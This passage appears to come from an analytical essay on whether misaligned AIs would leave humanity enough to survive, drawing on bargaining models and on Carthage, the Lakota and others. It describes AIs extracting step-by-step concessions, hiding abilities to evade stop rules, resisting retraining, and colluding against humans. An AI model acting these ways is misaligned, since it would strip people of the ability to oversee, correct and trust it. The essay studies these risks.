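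A long run of peaceful concessions is thus no evidence that the concessions will stop. In the middle case, the human share falls below 0.10 in the 81st period. The people who made the first concessions cared little about such distant losses, so they did not miscalculate, but those alive in the 81st period would bear the loss. If they needed 0.10 to live, they might fight as their share approached that level, since a subsistence threshold can make people prefer a gamble. By then, they would have only about a 10% chance of winning.

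War can also return if a small concession greatly shifts the odds of winning. Fearon suggests that rivers, fortifications and strategic territory such as the Golan Heights may be examples. The weaker side may then fight at once because it knows the other side cannot commit to stopping after the first gain. Complete disarmament, as in the two-round example, is a shift of this kind. Disarming in small steps might avoid the war but still leave people hungry. If the AI's chance of winning rose from 90% by one percentage point a year, the most it would concede to people would fall below 0.10 in the third year.

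Baliga and Sjöström call the wider problem "Ethelred's trap", after the English king who paid Danish invaders to leave and so made them a bigger threat. They add that a series of short-term deals may keep the peace if the side receiving the payments can at least promise to behave until the next payment. Even then, the side that keeps paying gets weaker.

Giving up the food supply can have the same effect as giving up weapons. An AI that feeds people can threaten to stop deliveries, and it may not need to fight. If control of the food supply raised the AI's chance of winning to 99% and cut its cost of war to 0.001 of the total being divided, it would concede at most 0.011 of that total. Goldstein expects AI capabilities to keep growing, so the AI might also gain strength even if people gave up nothing.

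### Would AIs dispossess people later?

In the 2024 thread under Leong's post, Wei Dai worried that AIs would keep the peace only until they grew stronger. Even if AIs proposed a way to guarantee the peace, people might not be able to tell whether it was a trick. Without credible assurances, Dai thought people would most likely lose their property fairly soon, all at once or gradually through scams, persuasion, blackmail and theft.

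Dai also doubted that the rest of society would protect them, because people would consume much more than they produced. Many such classes have lost their property or their lives, including landlords after communist takeovers.

Matthew Barnett did not answer this point directly in that thread. In a separate post, *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he predicts that misaligned AIs will seek legal rights, take jobs and trade their labour for property within existing institutions, because no single AI will be strong enough to overthrow them. Guive Assadi similarly argues in the AXRP podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026) that very capable AIs would want a system of property rights because it is so useful for coordinating.

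In a later exchange, Dai argued that once AIs produced everything of value, they would only have to agree to stop supporting people. Barnett thought such an agreement would be hard to reach because AIs would vary widely in intelligence, and some might be no smarter than people, so there would be no obvious line between productive AIs and unproductive humans. A coalition might just as easily form against property owners in general. AIs would also worry that taking people's wealth would set a precedent for taking theirs. People might also eventually upgrade their own intelligence and keep up.

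Dai replied that AIs might learn to align one another, so that large groups of them acted almost as one. Once they had developed all possible technology, they could probably also work out whether dispossessing people would ever cause the AIs trouble.

Barnett's argument about precedent is strongest while AIs are unsure which of them will be weak later. An AI that might need the protection of property law later has a reason to respect it now. This reason would disappear if AIs knew that their positions were secure, or could agree on a rule that left only humans unprotected. The argument also concerns sudden seizure more than gradual loss. In Fearon's model, the weaker side agrees to every new division, so its share can shrink without anyone breaking a rule.

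### Carthage

In 149 BC, Rome declared war on Carthage, a North African city it had already defeated in two wars. Carthage surrendered before any fighting with Rome began. The Roman Senate publicly promised that the Carthaginians would keep their freedom and their own laws if they sent hostages and obeyed the consuls, the Roman commanders. The Greek historian Appian writes in *The Punic Wars* that the Senate privately told the consuls to carry out secret instructions. The Carthaginians were suspicious because Rome offered no security for the hostages' return. But they were in too much danger to pass up any hope of peace, so they sent their children to Sicily as hostages.

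The consuls then crossed to Africa and demanded all the city's weapons. In Appian's account, one consul asked why people who sincerely wanted peace would need arms. The Carthaginian envoys replied that they had to defend themselves against Hasdrubal, whom they had condemned to death and who was now camped near the city with 20,000 men. The consul said he would deal with Hasdrubal, and the Carthaginians handed over their arms.

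The consul Censorinus waited until then to announce the final order. According to Appian, the Carthaginians had to leave their city, which Rome would raze, and settle at least ten miles from the sea. Many of them made their living from the sea, but Censorinus answered that they could still trade from there, since Rome itself was twelve miles inland. In Appian's version of the speech, he also insisted that Rome was keeping its promise, because "Carthage" meant the people and not the ground they lived on.

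The Carthaginians refused, made new weapons and held out for three years. In 146 BC, Roman troops took the city, killed many of its inhabitants and sold 50,000 survivors into slavery.

The Carthaginians gave up hostages and arms to avoid a war, and each demand they met left them less able to resist the next. They ended up at war anyway, without the arms and hostages they had handed over. An AI could make its demands in the same order, starting with the things people would need in order to refuse the later ones.

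But Carthage does not fit Fearon's model exactly. In the model, both sides know everything, and the stronger one demands more simply because it now can. Rome appears to have decided on its final demand beforehand and concealed it, so Carthage faced a lack of information as well as a commitment problem. The long siege also suggests that Carthage had kept more strength, including its walls and workshops, than the loss of its weapons implied.

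The speeches are less reliable than the order of events. Appian wrote about three centuries after the war. Polybius, who lived through it, explains in *The Third Punic War, 149-146 BCE* why he does not record speeches there, although most historians supplied suitable arguments for each side. Censorinus's definition of Carthage may therefore be a later invention. The speeches still show how an ancient writer understood the effect of disarmament. In Appian's account of a Roman debate after the previous war, a speaker argues that a people who had surrendered and lost their arms would take whatever Rome granted "in the light of a favor and not of a bargain".

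### The Lakota and the Black Hills

The Lakota are the western branch of the people whom American courts call the Sioux. In its 1980 decision in *United States v. Sioux Nation*, the US Supreme Court recounted how they lost the Black Hills of South Dakota. In the 1860s, Lakota fighters led by Red Cloud fought settlers and the US Army over their land. The war ended with the Fort Laramie treaty of 1868. The United States reserved a large territory for the Sioux, including the Black Hills, and agreed that no later transfer of this land would be valid unless three-quarters of the adult Sioux men signed.

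The Lakota won good terms in the 1868 Treaty of Fort Laramie because they could fight. The treaty's reservation covered about 25 million acres, according to a Supreme Court opinion. A historian writing in 1904 called the treaty the only case in which the US government had gone to war and then conceded everything its enemy demanded.

The treaty also provided food for four years, to help the Sioux become farmers, and let them hunt outside the reservation while there were enough buffalo. A historian whom the Court quotes says that under such arrangements, Native Americans generally came to depend on rations sooner than expected as settlers and officials restricted hunting, while farming developed slowly. The Sioux's right to rations ended in 1872, but Congress kept paying for them.

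For a time, the Army tried to keep gold prospectors out of the Black Hills. In 1875, a government commission offered $6 million for the land, but Sioux leaders would not sell for less than $70 million. That November, President Grant secretly decided that the Army should stop keeping miners out. The government then ordered Lakota hunters back to the reservation by the end of January, a deadline they could not meet in winter, and sent the Army after those who had not returned. The Lakota and their allies defeated George Custer's troops at the Little Bighorn in June 1876. The Army took the weapons and horses of those who later surrendered, which left them completely dependent on government food.

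In August 1876, Congress declared that it would stop paying for rations unless the Sioux gave up the Black Hills and their hunting grounds outside the reservation. Government commissioners brought a prepared agreement that promised food for as long as the Sioux needed it. Only 10% of the adult men signed, though the treaty required three-quarters. Congress made the agreement law anyway in February 1877 and took about 7.5 million acres, about 30% of the reservation.

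The government kept supplying food. In the lawsuit over the Black Hills, it argued that spending at least $43 million on rations over three-quarters of a century showed it had acted in the Sioux's interest. The Court of Claims, a lower federal court, disagreed. The historian quoted by the Court writes that there was never enough food for a full ration, and that people on some American reservations were starving or close to it every year for 25 years after the Civil War. Officials and soldiers generally thought it better to feed than to fight, while many members of Congress saw rations as a gift they should end as soon as possible. The rations fit the bargaining model fairly well, since a people who might still cause trouble received a small concession, but it was less than they needed and came with new conditions, including school attendance for their children.

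A legal remedy came very late. The Sioux could not take their claim to court until Congress passed a special law in 1920, and they lost their first case in 1942. In 1980, the Supreme Court upheld an award of $17.1 million, the estimated value of the Black Hills in 1877, plus 5% simple interest a year, or about $105 million in total. The award did not return the land, and the Sioux have refused the money. In an undated introduction to Blackmun's opinion in *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians*, Jace Weaver puts the unclaimed sum at more than $2 billion.

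This history weakens Barnett's argument that a powerful group will respect others' property for fear of setting a precedent. Congress could take treaty land without making most white citizens fear for their own farms, because American law put the tribes in a separate category. In 1903, the Supreme Court confirmed that Congress could pass laws that conflicted with its treaties with Native Americans. AIs might put humans in a separate category too. The same legal system did eventually hold the government liable, which suggests that a stronger side's own rules can restrain it to some extent, although a judgment that takes a century would come too late for people who need food now.

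### Weak peoples whose settlements lasted

Carthage and the Lakota are familiar examples because their settlements failed, so they don't show how often such settlements fail. They may also make disarmament look more important than it would be in a conflict with AI. Lakota fighters could inflict serious losses on the US Army, so they had a lot of bargaining power to lose. If an AI already had a 99.9% chance of winning and its losses from war were 0.001, complete disarmament would lower the most it would concede for peace only from 0.002 to 0.001, so people would have had little protection even before disarming.

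Carthage had lived at peace with Rome for about fifty years before 149 BC, despite being partly disarmed. According to Appian, the terms that ended the previous war required it to give up its elephants and all but ten of its warships, and to pay 250 talents of silver a year for fifty years. Rome would have lost those payments by destroying the city, and it declared war about two years after they were due to end. The timing doesn't prove that the payments kept the peace, because Rome had been busy with other wars, and Carthage had just broken the treaty by fighting Numidia, a neighbouring kingdom allied to Rome. For decades during the peace, Numidia had been taking Carthaginian land piece by piece, while the treaty barred Carthage from fighting back without Roman permission.

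The people of Åland, a group of islands between Sweden and Finland, have done much better. Most of the roughly 30,000 islanders speak Swedish. In 1921, the League of Nations left the islands under Finnish rule, and Finland guaranteed the islanders' language, self-government and limits on land purchases by outsiders. Ten states also agreed that nobody would fortify the islands. Finland sent troops there during the Second World War but left self-government in place, and the arrangement has lasted more than a century.

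Finland could have overrun the islands at almost any time. But it had little to gain from doing so, its own laws protected the islanders, and Sweden and other states had an interest in the agreement. None of these protections depended on the islanders having weapons.

Costa Rica, a more direct test of outside protection, could do without an army partly because other countries kept theirs. It abolished its army in December 1948. Exiles based in Nicaragua invaded later that month, and another force invaded in 1955. The Organization of American States stepped in both times, and in 1955 the United States sold Costa Rica four fighter planes for a dollar each.

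If all of humanity disarmed, no armed country would be left to defend people. Other AIs could do so, but only if they had their own reasons to and were strong enough to inflict serious losses on an attacker. Otherwise, people would have to rely on the stronger AI's restraint, or on being worth more to it alive, as Carthage was while it still owed Rome money.

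## What could keep the human share above subsistence?

People who had lost the means to fight might still keep enough to live on if an AI needed their work, stood to lose something by falling out with them, or cared what happened to them. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, a paper by Aydin Mohseni, models how much of each it would take. Other writers put more trust in law. If AIs owned property and traded with people, they might have their own reasons to respect people's property.

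### What people had before AI, and what they get if bargaining fails

In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (December 2024) proposed letting AIs own property and make contracts. Steven Byrnes replied in the comments that a negotiated settlement with powerful AIs could amount to extortion. He argued that war would become less risky for the AIs over time, so their offers would get worse, until all they offered was a painless death for people who didn't resist. Barnett accepted that extortion could happen but did not think it would leave people worse off than if AIs had never existed, because the economy creates more value than it uses up.

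Mohseni's central distinction between what people had before AI and their fallback if bargaining fails shows why that doesn't follow. The bargain depends on the fallback, not on what they had before, and the fallback can be much worse.

In the model, a human share of x gives people a welfare of 1 − e^(−sx), where s is how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, people hold everything and s is 1, so their welfare is 1 − e^(−1), or 0.632. If AI raises s to 10, people need only a tenth of the resources to live as well as before. Staying alive takes a smaller share, m, which is 0.04 in this example.

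If bargaining fails, people lose some of their earlier welfare, either in a war or because the AI outbids them for land and energy. If they would lose 80% of it, they would be better off accepting a 2% share than refusing, although that share gives them less than a third of their earlier welfare and only half of what they need to survive. This could happen even if the economy as a whole were far richer than before.

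Barnett would be right about an AI that could get everything it wanted without taking anything from people, because people would then lose nothing if bargaining failed. Barnett expects something close to this. Hunter-gatherers rarely stand in the way of anyone's goals today, and harming humans should become easier but less important as they lose influence. Mohseni accepts this for an AI that has no use for what people own. The point doesn't apply to an AI with insatiable goals, which can always use more land and energy.

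### Two kinds of leverage

An AI that cares nothing for people will give them a share only if they have leverage. One kind of leverage is the AI's dependence on people, measured as the fraction of its output that it would lose without their work and institutions. The other is the cost that people can impose on the AI if bargaining fails, as a fraction of the most it could produce. The AI will concede a share only if

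share < dependence + cost of failure.

A fully independent AI would consider only its loss from failure, which is 0.06 in the running example. It could therefore concede the 0.04 that people need to survive, but not the 0.10 that would restore their earlier welfare. If people also did work worth 5% of its output, and it would still lose 0.06 from failure, it would concede up to 0.11, which is enough to meet either standard.

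Under Mohseni's theorem, a bargain with a fully independent AI can restore people's pre-AI welfare only if the share this requires is smaller than the loss they can impose on the AI. This is a higher standard than subsistence, but the same algebra applies to both, because the AI compares the share it gives up with what it would lose if bargaining failed, however people use their share. In a war, that loss is 1 − p + c_A. Replacing the share needed for pre-AI welfare with the subsistence share m gives the earlier condition, m ≤ 1 − p + c_A.

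The two kinds of leverage change differently as an AI becomes more capable. An AI that becomes a hundred times as productive loses a hundred times as much output without people, but it also produces a hundred times as much alone, so its dependence on them stays the same. It becomes less dependent only when it can replace what people do. The damage people can do, however, can matter less to the AI even if they lose none of their power to do it. If they can destroy 0.6 units of output, that is 6% of what an AI producing 10 units can make, but only 0.06% for one producing 1,000.

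Leverage makes a large enough share possible, but the two sides may still agree on a smaller one. Mohseni assumes they choose the split that maximizes the product of their gains over their fallbacks, with each side's gain weighted by its bargaining power. Bargaining power covers advantages such as patience and speed. (Mohseni uses p for the AI's bargaining power, but here p is still its chance of winning a war.) Suppose that without a deal, the fully independent AI would lose 0.06 and people would get nothing. With equal bargaining power, people get a share of about 0.028, which is too little to live on. If they have three times the AI's bargaining power, they get about 0.042, just above m.

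The AI's bargaining power can hurt people long before the AI becomes independent. On one path that Mohseni computes, people need a third of the resources to live as well as before, and the AI's independence and bargaining power grow together. A bargain that gives people at least that third remains possible until the AI could produce about 67% of its output alone. But people become worse off than before when the AI could produce only about 34% alone, because by then it can insist on better terms for itself.

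Competition among AIs for human partners would raise the human share, but never above the value of what people supply. If several similar groups of people can all supply what the AI needs, however, they undercut one another until each gets only what it would have without a deal.

People therefore have leverage if they control something the AI can't get elsewhere. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5% of people control the AI's computing supplies. They stay better off than before, even if the AI doesn't care about them, until it is more than 92% independent. For everyone else to stay better off, the AI must care about them a great deal when it is only half independent. This gap depends on the assumption that everyone else has less bargaining power and more to lose. Without that assumption, they would need no care at the halfway point either. Likewise, an AI that needed only some people's work would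 have to feed only those people, and could ignore everyone else's m.

### How much would an AI have to care?

People with no leverage would depend on the AI's concern for them. Mohseni models an AI whose payoff is a weighted average of its own output and human welfare. The weight on human welfare, α, ranges from 0, where the AI ignores people, to 1, where only their welfare counts.

Let k be the AI's output per unit of resources, x the share people need to live as well as before AI, and b their pre-AI welfare of 0.632. By leaving people that share, the AI gives up kx of output and gains b of human welfare. It prefers this to leaving them nothing only if αb is greater than (1 − α)kx, which means that

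α > kx / (kx + b).

The table applies this formula to both standards. For survival, m replaces x, and 0.33, the welfare people get from m, replaces b.

| AI's output per unit of resources (k) | Share that restores pre-AI welfare | Least α for that share | Share needed to survive (m) | Least α for survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.04 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.92 |
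| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.61 | 0.0004 | 0.55 |

Aiming only for human survival hardly reduces how much the AI must care about people (α), because people living at subsistence also have less welfare for the AI to value. A lower α would be enough if the AI put special weight on keeping people alive.

These are all minimum values. They ensure that the AI prefers leaving people the share to leaving them nothing, but an AI with enough bargaining power could choose any share between those two. If the AI has all the bargaining power, the first figure in the table rises from 0.61 to 0.73.

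In the last row, human needs shrink as fast as the AI's output grows, so the required care doesn't change. Expansion into space alone can produce this result. The product kx is what the AI could make from the resources people need. If the AI acquires a hundred times as many resources and uses them no better, k rises a hundredfold and x falls a hundredfold, so kx stays the same. The required care rises only if the AI finds better uses for people's own land and energy faster than people learn to live on less. Mohseni doubts that people can keep pace forever, since technology can reduce their need for land, food and energy only so far.

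The exact numbers mean little, because they depend on the units. If we double the scale on which we measure human welfare, b becomes 1.264 and the 0.61 in the first row falls to 0.44, although nothing about the AI or the people has changed. But α has to approach 1 in any fixed units if kx grows without limit.

This also makes the earlier dispute about slight concern more precise. An AI with α = 0.5 would give up at most 6.3% of its resources to restore people's earlier welfare if k were 10, and only 0.06% if k were 1,000, even though its concern for people is the same in both cases. The hopeful estimates assumed an AI that would give up a fixed fraction, however much it could do with the resources.

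Mohseni's conclusion that near-perfect alignment is necessary therefore depends on a premise about insatiable goals, namely that as the AI becomes more capable, it values an extra unit of resources more and more relative to how much people value it. Mohseni tested this premise on 16,384 combinations of the model's parameters. About 42% of them required an α of at least 0.9 when the value of the AI's output grew with its capability, compared with none when that value didn't grow. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose and are not probabilities, but they show how much of the pessimism comes from this premise.

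An AI might also learn to care about a measurable stand-in for human welfare. If half of its concern tracked people's actual welfare and the other half didn't respond to it, an α of 0.9 would have the same effect as an α of 0.82.

### Keeping care from dying out

Caring AIs could be displaced by others, because they can't use what they leave to people for their own growth. Suppose one kind of AI leaves people a tenth of its resources and another leaves them nothing, and each grows in proportion to what it keeps. The uncaring kind will spread unless sanctions take more than a tenth of its resources on average. If monitors catch half of the uncaring AIs and remove 30% of their resources, the average loss is 15% and the caring AIs survive. If monitors catch only 30% of them, the average loss falls to 9% and the uncaring AIs displace the caring ones.

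The danger is greater if the monitors are AIs from the same population, because detection gets worse as uncaring AIs spread. If monitors catch half of the uncaring AIs when these are very rare, caring AIs can survive only while fewer than a third of all AIs are uncaring. A smaller human share is easier to protect. If each caring AI leaves people only 4%, caring AIs can survive until about 73% of all AIs are uncaring.

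When several AIs care about people, each might also leave it to the others to support humans. Each benefits when people do well, whoever provides for them, so the AIs that care less hold back until those that care more have given all they have. The most generous AIs then grow the slowest. Mohseni therefore concludes that every AI with substantial resources has to care enough about people, and that one well-aligned AI can't protect them indefinitely.

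### Trade under contract

Law might protect people without requiring AIs to care about them. The legal scholar Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein want AIs to have the right to own property, make contracts and sue for damages. Under present law, an AI is property, and its owner can delete or retrain it at will. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that this gives a misaligned AI a reason to attack before people shut it down.

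In their model, each side gets 3,000 if both leave the other alone and 1,000 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each. A contract not to fight wouldn't help, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack.

Courts can enforce small contracts, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time. If each exchange is worth 3 to each side, after 1,667 exchanges each has gained more than the 5,000 it could get by attacking. Salib and Goldstein think this prospect would keep the peace. They cite evidence that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have traded for generations have less conflict between the two groups today.

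The calculation leaves out impatience, which Salib and Goldstein expect only to increase the number of exchanges needed. But if each exchange counts for 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000, and attacking remains better. Trade is better only if the reduction is less than 0.06% per exchange. With one exchange a day, that means an AI can discount the future by up to about 20% a year. With one a month, the limit is about 0.7% a year.

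Trade doesn't remove the danger of a panic either. A side that expects an attack still does better by attacking and getting 1,000 than by trading and getting nothing. So peace requires that each side trusts the other to keep trading, and that neither knows when the trade will end. If the AI could foresee when people would have nothing left to offer, it would lose its reason to keep the peace as that date approached, and people would have a reason to attack before then.

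Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal fails if people have nothing to offer. People could sell land and other resources, but only once. After that, their labor would have to be worth paying for, and Salib and Goldstein say that comparative advantage doesn't guarantee this. They also exclude AIs strong enough to overpower humanity reliably, which might need nothing from people. In Mohseni's terms, the gains from trade disappear when the AI no longer depends on people.

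In a footnote, Salib and Goldstein suggest that people could keep some leverage after that with an automatic system that would destroy resources the AI valued if it took over. They compare it to Dead Hand, the Russian system that could launch nuclear weapons even if the country's leaders were dead. As with any threat of sabotage, their system would have to destroy at least m to protect people from an AI that was certain to win.

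### The fear of being next

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi, who works for an AI company, makes a case for property rights that doesn't depend on people having anything to sell. The other 49 American states could change the constitution to seize Alaska's roughly $1 trillion of property, and they would easily win a war over it. Assadi thinks the main reason they don't is that everyone else would then fear for their own property and would work and invest less. After the Bolsheviks abolished most private property in Russia, industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%, though a civil war was also under way.

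In Mohseni's model, an economic collapse of this kind would be part of the cost of failure. The prospect of collapse could protect people even if the AIs didn't need them, as long as seizing their share would cost the AIs more than the share was worth.

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Assadi on AXRP, raised an objection close to Wei Dai's, that AIs could dispossess people who produced nothing without threatening anyone who still did useful work. Assadi replied that today's useful AIs would expect newer ones to replace them, which would leave them in the same position as humans.

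Assadi's argument can be illustrated with an economy in which the best AIs do 60% of the work, weaker AIs do 40% and humans do none. If the best AIs took human property, the weaker ones might demand higher wages or refuse to work. If the weaker AIs produced a tenth less as a result, total output would fall by 4%, so taking 4% of the resources from people would gain nothing. If people held only a billionth, even a tiny disturbance would outweigh the gain. The argument is therefore much stronger for a tiny share that is enough to live on than for a large one.

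Filan pointed out that the best AIs might also seize the weaker ones' computers and run copies of themselves on them, which conquerors of Alaska couldn't do with Alaskans. Assadi answered that the weaker AIs could threaten to destroy their own hardware, and that an economy might always need small, cheap AIs for simple work. Both thought the security of such hardware was an open question.

Assadi names three other arrangements that AIs might prefer to universal property rights. A single superintelligent AI could own everything, the AIs that were best at coordinating could protect only each other, or all AIs could exclude humans. Assadi thinks the last two are unlikely if many kinds of AI join the human economy gradually, since there would be no obvious way to decide whom to exclude. But property rights would not restrain one AI that quickly outgrew the whole economy, because it would need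 nobody else's work or investment. Assadi puts the risk of a disaster such as human extinction or enslavement at 5–10% if AIs have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't.

### Tasmania and the Cherokee

Tasmania is the case that troubles Assadi most. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia about 12,000 years ago, and its small population gradually lost much of its technology. In the 19th century, European settlers killed many Tasmanians and moved the survivors to a penal colony, where most of them died. Assadi knows of no clearer example of a stronger group taking everything from a weaker one and gaining by it.

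Assadi gave two reasons why AIs might behave differently from the settlers in Tasmania. First, the gap in technology between the settlers and the Tasmanians was enormous. Second, the two peoples had never shared a system of property, and the settlers didn't find a Tasmanian government they could negotiate with. Filan replied that the gap between AIs and people would presumably become just as large one day. Assadi agreed but expected AIs and people to have lived under the same property law for a long time by then.

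The history of the Cherokee weakens the second reason. They had treaties with the United States, had adopted modern farming and had set up a government much like the American one, yet they lost their land in Georgia in the 1830s. Assadi argues that taking the land was irrational, because it taught other tribes not to trust American promises and made later wars more costly. But a shared system didn't protect the Cherokee, and AIs might make the same kind of mistake.

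Assadi considers Thomas Jefferson's earlier policy towards Native Americans rational, though not just. Jefferson wanted tribes to give up most of their land in return for ploughs and training. With modern farming, they might need only about a tenth of their land. An AI could similarly offer people technology that reduced m in exchange for most of what they owned. They could live on what remained, but they would have less to bargain with later and might depend on the AI to keep the technology working.

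### Who would enforce the law?

Mohseni objects that proposals based on law would still need an AI that was on people's side, because people with no leverage could not enforce the law themselves. If another AI enforced it, people would depend on how much that AI cared about them. If an AI obeyed the law because of something built into it, that would be a form of alignment.

This leaves out Assadi's case, in which AIs enforce the law because they need it themselves. Mohseni's model can include that case by counting the loss AIs would suffer if they dispossessed people. Assadi and Mohseni can therefore agree on the condition for a lasting human share, but they disagree about whether that loss would remain large enough as AIs became more capable.

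Byrnes gives a reason to doubt that laws would protect the human share. Human laws work partly because nearly everyone wants to follow the accepted rules, and Byrnes guesses that about 1% of people lack this desire. If almost every judge, soldier and police officer lacked it, a society would have to worry constantly about who had access to weapons and money. Barnett, by contrast, thinks that most social behaviour comes from culture rather than biology, so AIs facing similar problems would adopt similar habits. But AIs might develop reliable habits for dealing with one another that leave people out.

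### What to agree on while people still have leverage

Early commitments help in Mohseni's model. In a two-period version, people can stop the transition to a more capable and independent AI after the first period, or let it continue and bargain again. As in the two-round disarmament example, they may stop it even when both sides could gain from continuing, because they expect worse terms later. If the AI could commit in advance to people's later share, they would never stop a transition that could benefit both sides.

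A moderately caring AI doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In Mohseni's numerical example, when the AI doesn't care about people at all, they stop the transition in 65% of the later situations tested, leaving both sides worse off. When α, which measures how much the AI cares, is 0.8, this rises to 86%. The caring AI already gives people everything in the first period, so they have more to lose by continuing. These wasteful refusals disappear only when α reaches about 0.995.

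An early commitment to keep the human share above subsistence would have to be enforceable against an AI that might later be clever enough to get around it. Its terms would also depend on each side's bargaining strength when they agreed to it. If people waited until the AI no longer needed them, they would have very little to offer in return for the guarantee.

Humans would need to know how much time they had. Mohseni recommends tracking how much of the labour, chips and electricity behind AI still depends on people, as well as how capable AI has become. A rule to stop any AI above a certain level of ability would encourage AIs to hide what they could do. If tests caught 40% of the AIs that did so, an AI would gain by hiding its abilities whenever the burden of hiding them was less than 60% of the benefit it expected from being allowed to continue. This applies even to an AI that cares about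 people, so catching an AI hiding its abilities would not prove that it was misaligned.

The model also implies that peace terms would be safer for people if they preserved people's ability to impose costs greater than m, since that is the only leverage left against an independent AI. If a small group controlled the chips, everyone else would need an enforceable claim on that group as well as on the AI.

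The terms could also cover the kinds of goals developers give AIs. If an AI's goal gained nothing from having more than 90% of the resources, the AI would lose nothing by leaving people the other 10%. Very slight concern for people, or a very small loss from conflict, would then be enough to make it do so. Yudkowsky's doubt applies here, because an AI with many goals would have a reason to take the rest if even one of them were open-ended. An AI that left resources unused would also grow more slowly than one that took everything, so developers or monitors would still have to penalise AIs that took more.

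Even an AI that wanted little might resist correction. Mohseni considers people who value the power to correct an AI as well as what they consume. If they weighted the two equally and used their full control to correct the AI half the time, the AI would need an α of up to 0.5 to accept this. Better oversight would raise that figure, because the AI would lose more by submitting to it. Developers would therefore need to give AIs limited goals while they could still retrain them, since an AI that already wanted everything would have a reason to prevent retraining.

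## What does bare survival protect, and what does it leave out?

If an AI left people a share above m and never took it back, they would stay alive, but they would also want to live well, have descendants, run their own affairs and be able to escape bad terms later. A small share protects some of these goods much better than others, because some need only a minimum amount of resources, some grow with the fraction of the total that people hold, and some need power.

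If the resources within reach are 10^20 times today's economy, and humans keep one billionth of them but can't defend it, humans have 100 billion times what they have now. If a tenth of today's economy is enough to keep everyone alive, their share is far above m. The table compares this share with one that is only half of m.

| Good | What it needs | One billionth of the total, without power | Half of m |
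|---|---|---|---|
| Lives of people now living | A minimum amount | Safe while the AI keeps to the terms | At most about half the people live |
| Their welfare | More than the minimum, and decent treatment | Could be very high | Poor even for those who live |
| Future generations | A minimum amount to continue, a large fraction to reach their greatest possible numbers | Could continue, in a tiny fraction of the possible numbers | A smaller population might continue |
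| Control over their own affairs | Power | As much as the AI allows | As much as the AI allows |
| Later recovery | Power, and resources that are still available | Only if the AI allows it | Only if the AI allows it |

### Living well on a tiny fraction

People need the same amount of food however much the AI has. Their welfare could be high even with one billionth of the total, because that share would be 100 billion times today's economy, more than they could use for a long time. At 2% growth a year, the human economy would take about 1,280 years to reach that limit.

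The forum post *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* gives a reason to expect decent treatment too. People have often treated animals and conquered populations badly because they gained something from it, such as cheap meat or labour. A technologically mature AI would gain nothing from people, so it would have no practical reason to keep them in bad conditions. If it cared about them even slightly, it could run their part of the world very well with a fraction of the resources it set aside for them.

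One commenter called this balance fragile, because an AI that valued people a little less would let them die out, and one that valued them a little more would share power with them. Another pointed out that people wouldn't get to choose what kind of existence the AI preserved, and that it might do no more than store scans of their brains.

The argument also barely covers a share just above m. An AI that has promised only enough food could leave people cold, ill and badly housed without any motive for cruelty.

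### Descendants

Keeping people alive and keeping humanity going are separate promises. An AI could feed everyone now living but allow no children, in which case its obligations would end in little more than a century. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests the reverse in its comments, where a very stingy AI might let everyone die and restart humanity later from genetic data and internet archives.

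A population can survive on modest resources for as long as the supply lasts, but its possible size depends on the fraction of the total it holds. If a very good life took ten times today's average resources, one billionth of the total would support about 8 × 10^19 people at a time. The whole would support a billion times as many at the same standard of living.

Resources also limit how long a civilisation can last. According to the forum post, even the universe's energy will eventually run short, and a civilisation with a tiny share will have to shrink or end sooner than one of the same size with a larger share.

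### How much is one billionth worth?

People disagree about the value of such a share partly because they disagree about how value grows with resources. Let R be the resources humans have, in multiples of today's economy, and let extinction have a value of zero. The table gives four possible rules for how value grows with R and, for each, the fraction of the greatest possible value that people would keep.

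| How value grows | Formula | Value kept with one billionth of the total |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to resources | R | One billionth |
| More slowly as resources increase, but without limit | log10(1 + R) | 55% |
| More slowly as resources increase, up to a limit | R/(1 + R) | All but about one part in 100 billion |
| Only having enough counts | 1 if R is enough, otherwise 0 | All of it |

These fractions also show what people would risk to get more. Suppose they could exchange their billionth of the resources for a gamble between getting everything and going extinct. Someone who valued resources in proportion to their amount would take the gamble if the chance of getting everything were more than one in a billion. Someone who followed the logarithmic rule would take it only if the chance were above 55%, and someone who cared only about having enough would never take it.

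Half of m gives poor results under every rule. With R at 0.05, people keep at most 5% of the possible value, even without counting the deaths.

The diminishing and proportional rules can both be right, the first about one person's welfare and the second about the number of people who can enjoy it. More resources may hardly improve a person's welfare after a certain point, but they keep increasing the number of people who can live that well. People who think that creating more good lives makes the world better will therefore tend to prefer the proportional rule, while those who care only about how well existing people live will tend to prefer one of the other rules.

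The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defended a version of the last rule in 1987. He argued that it matters morally whether each person has enough, but not whether some have more than others once everyone does. On this view, there is nothing wrong with an AI owning nearly everything, as long as people have enough. But Frankfurt's "enough" means more than staying alive, so a share just above m could still fall short. His argument is also about how to divide things among those who exist, so it doesn't settle whether it is a loss if trillions of possible people never live. Egalitarian critics agree that everyone should have enough but deny that this is all that matters about a division.

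### The dispute over 0.00002%

A public prediction market on how advanced AI might lead to a good outcome defined "okay" as achieving at least 20% of the greatest possible value. A reader on a forum asked why 20% was okay but 0.00002% was not. The reader expected the smaller share to feel great. It would be about 800 of the roughly 4 billion galaxies within reach.

One reader replied that both figures feel the same today only because both are unimaginably large, and that people would feel the millionfold difference once they reached the limit of what they had. Another compared the smaller figure to surviving Russian roulette but not winning the lottery, which is still an okay result. A third objected to warnings that AI will probably end badly if "badly" includes a flourishing human civilisation across hundreds of galaxies.

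The reply defending the 20% threshold called it arbitrary and personal. Its reasoning was that, given how bad things looked, about 20% was worth accepting, but anything much lower was a reason to keep looking for something better.

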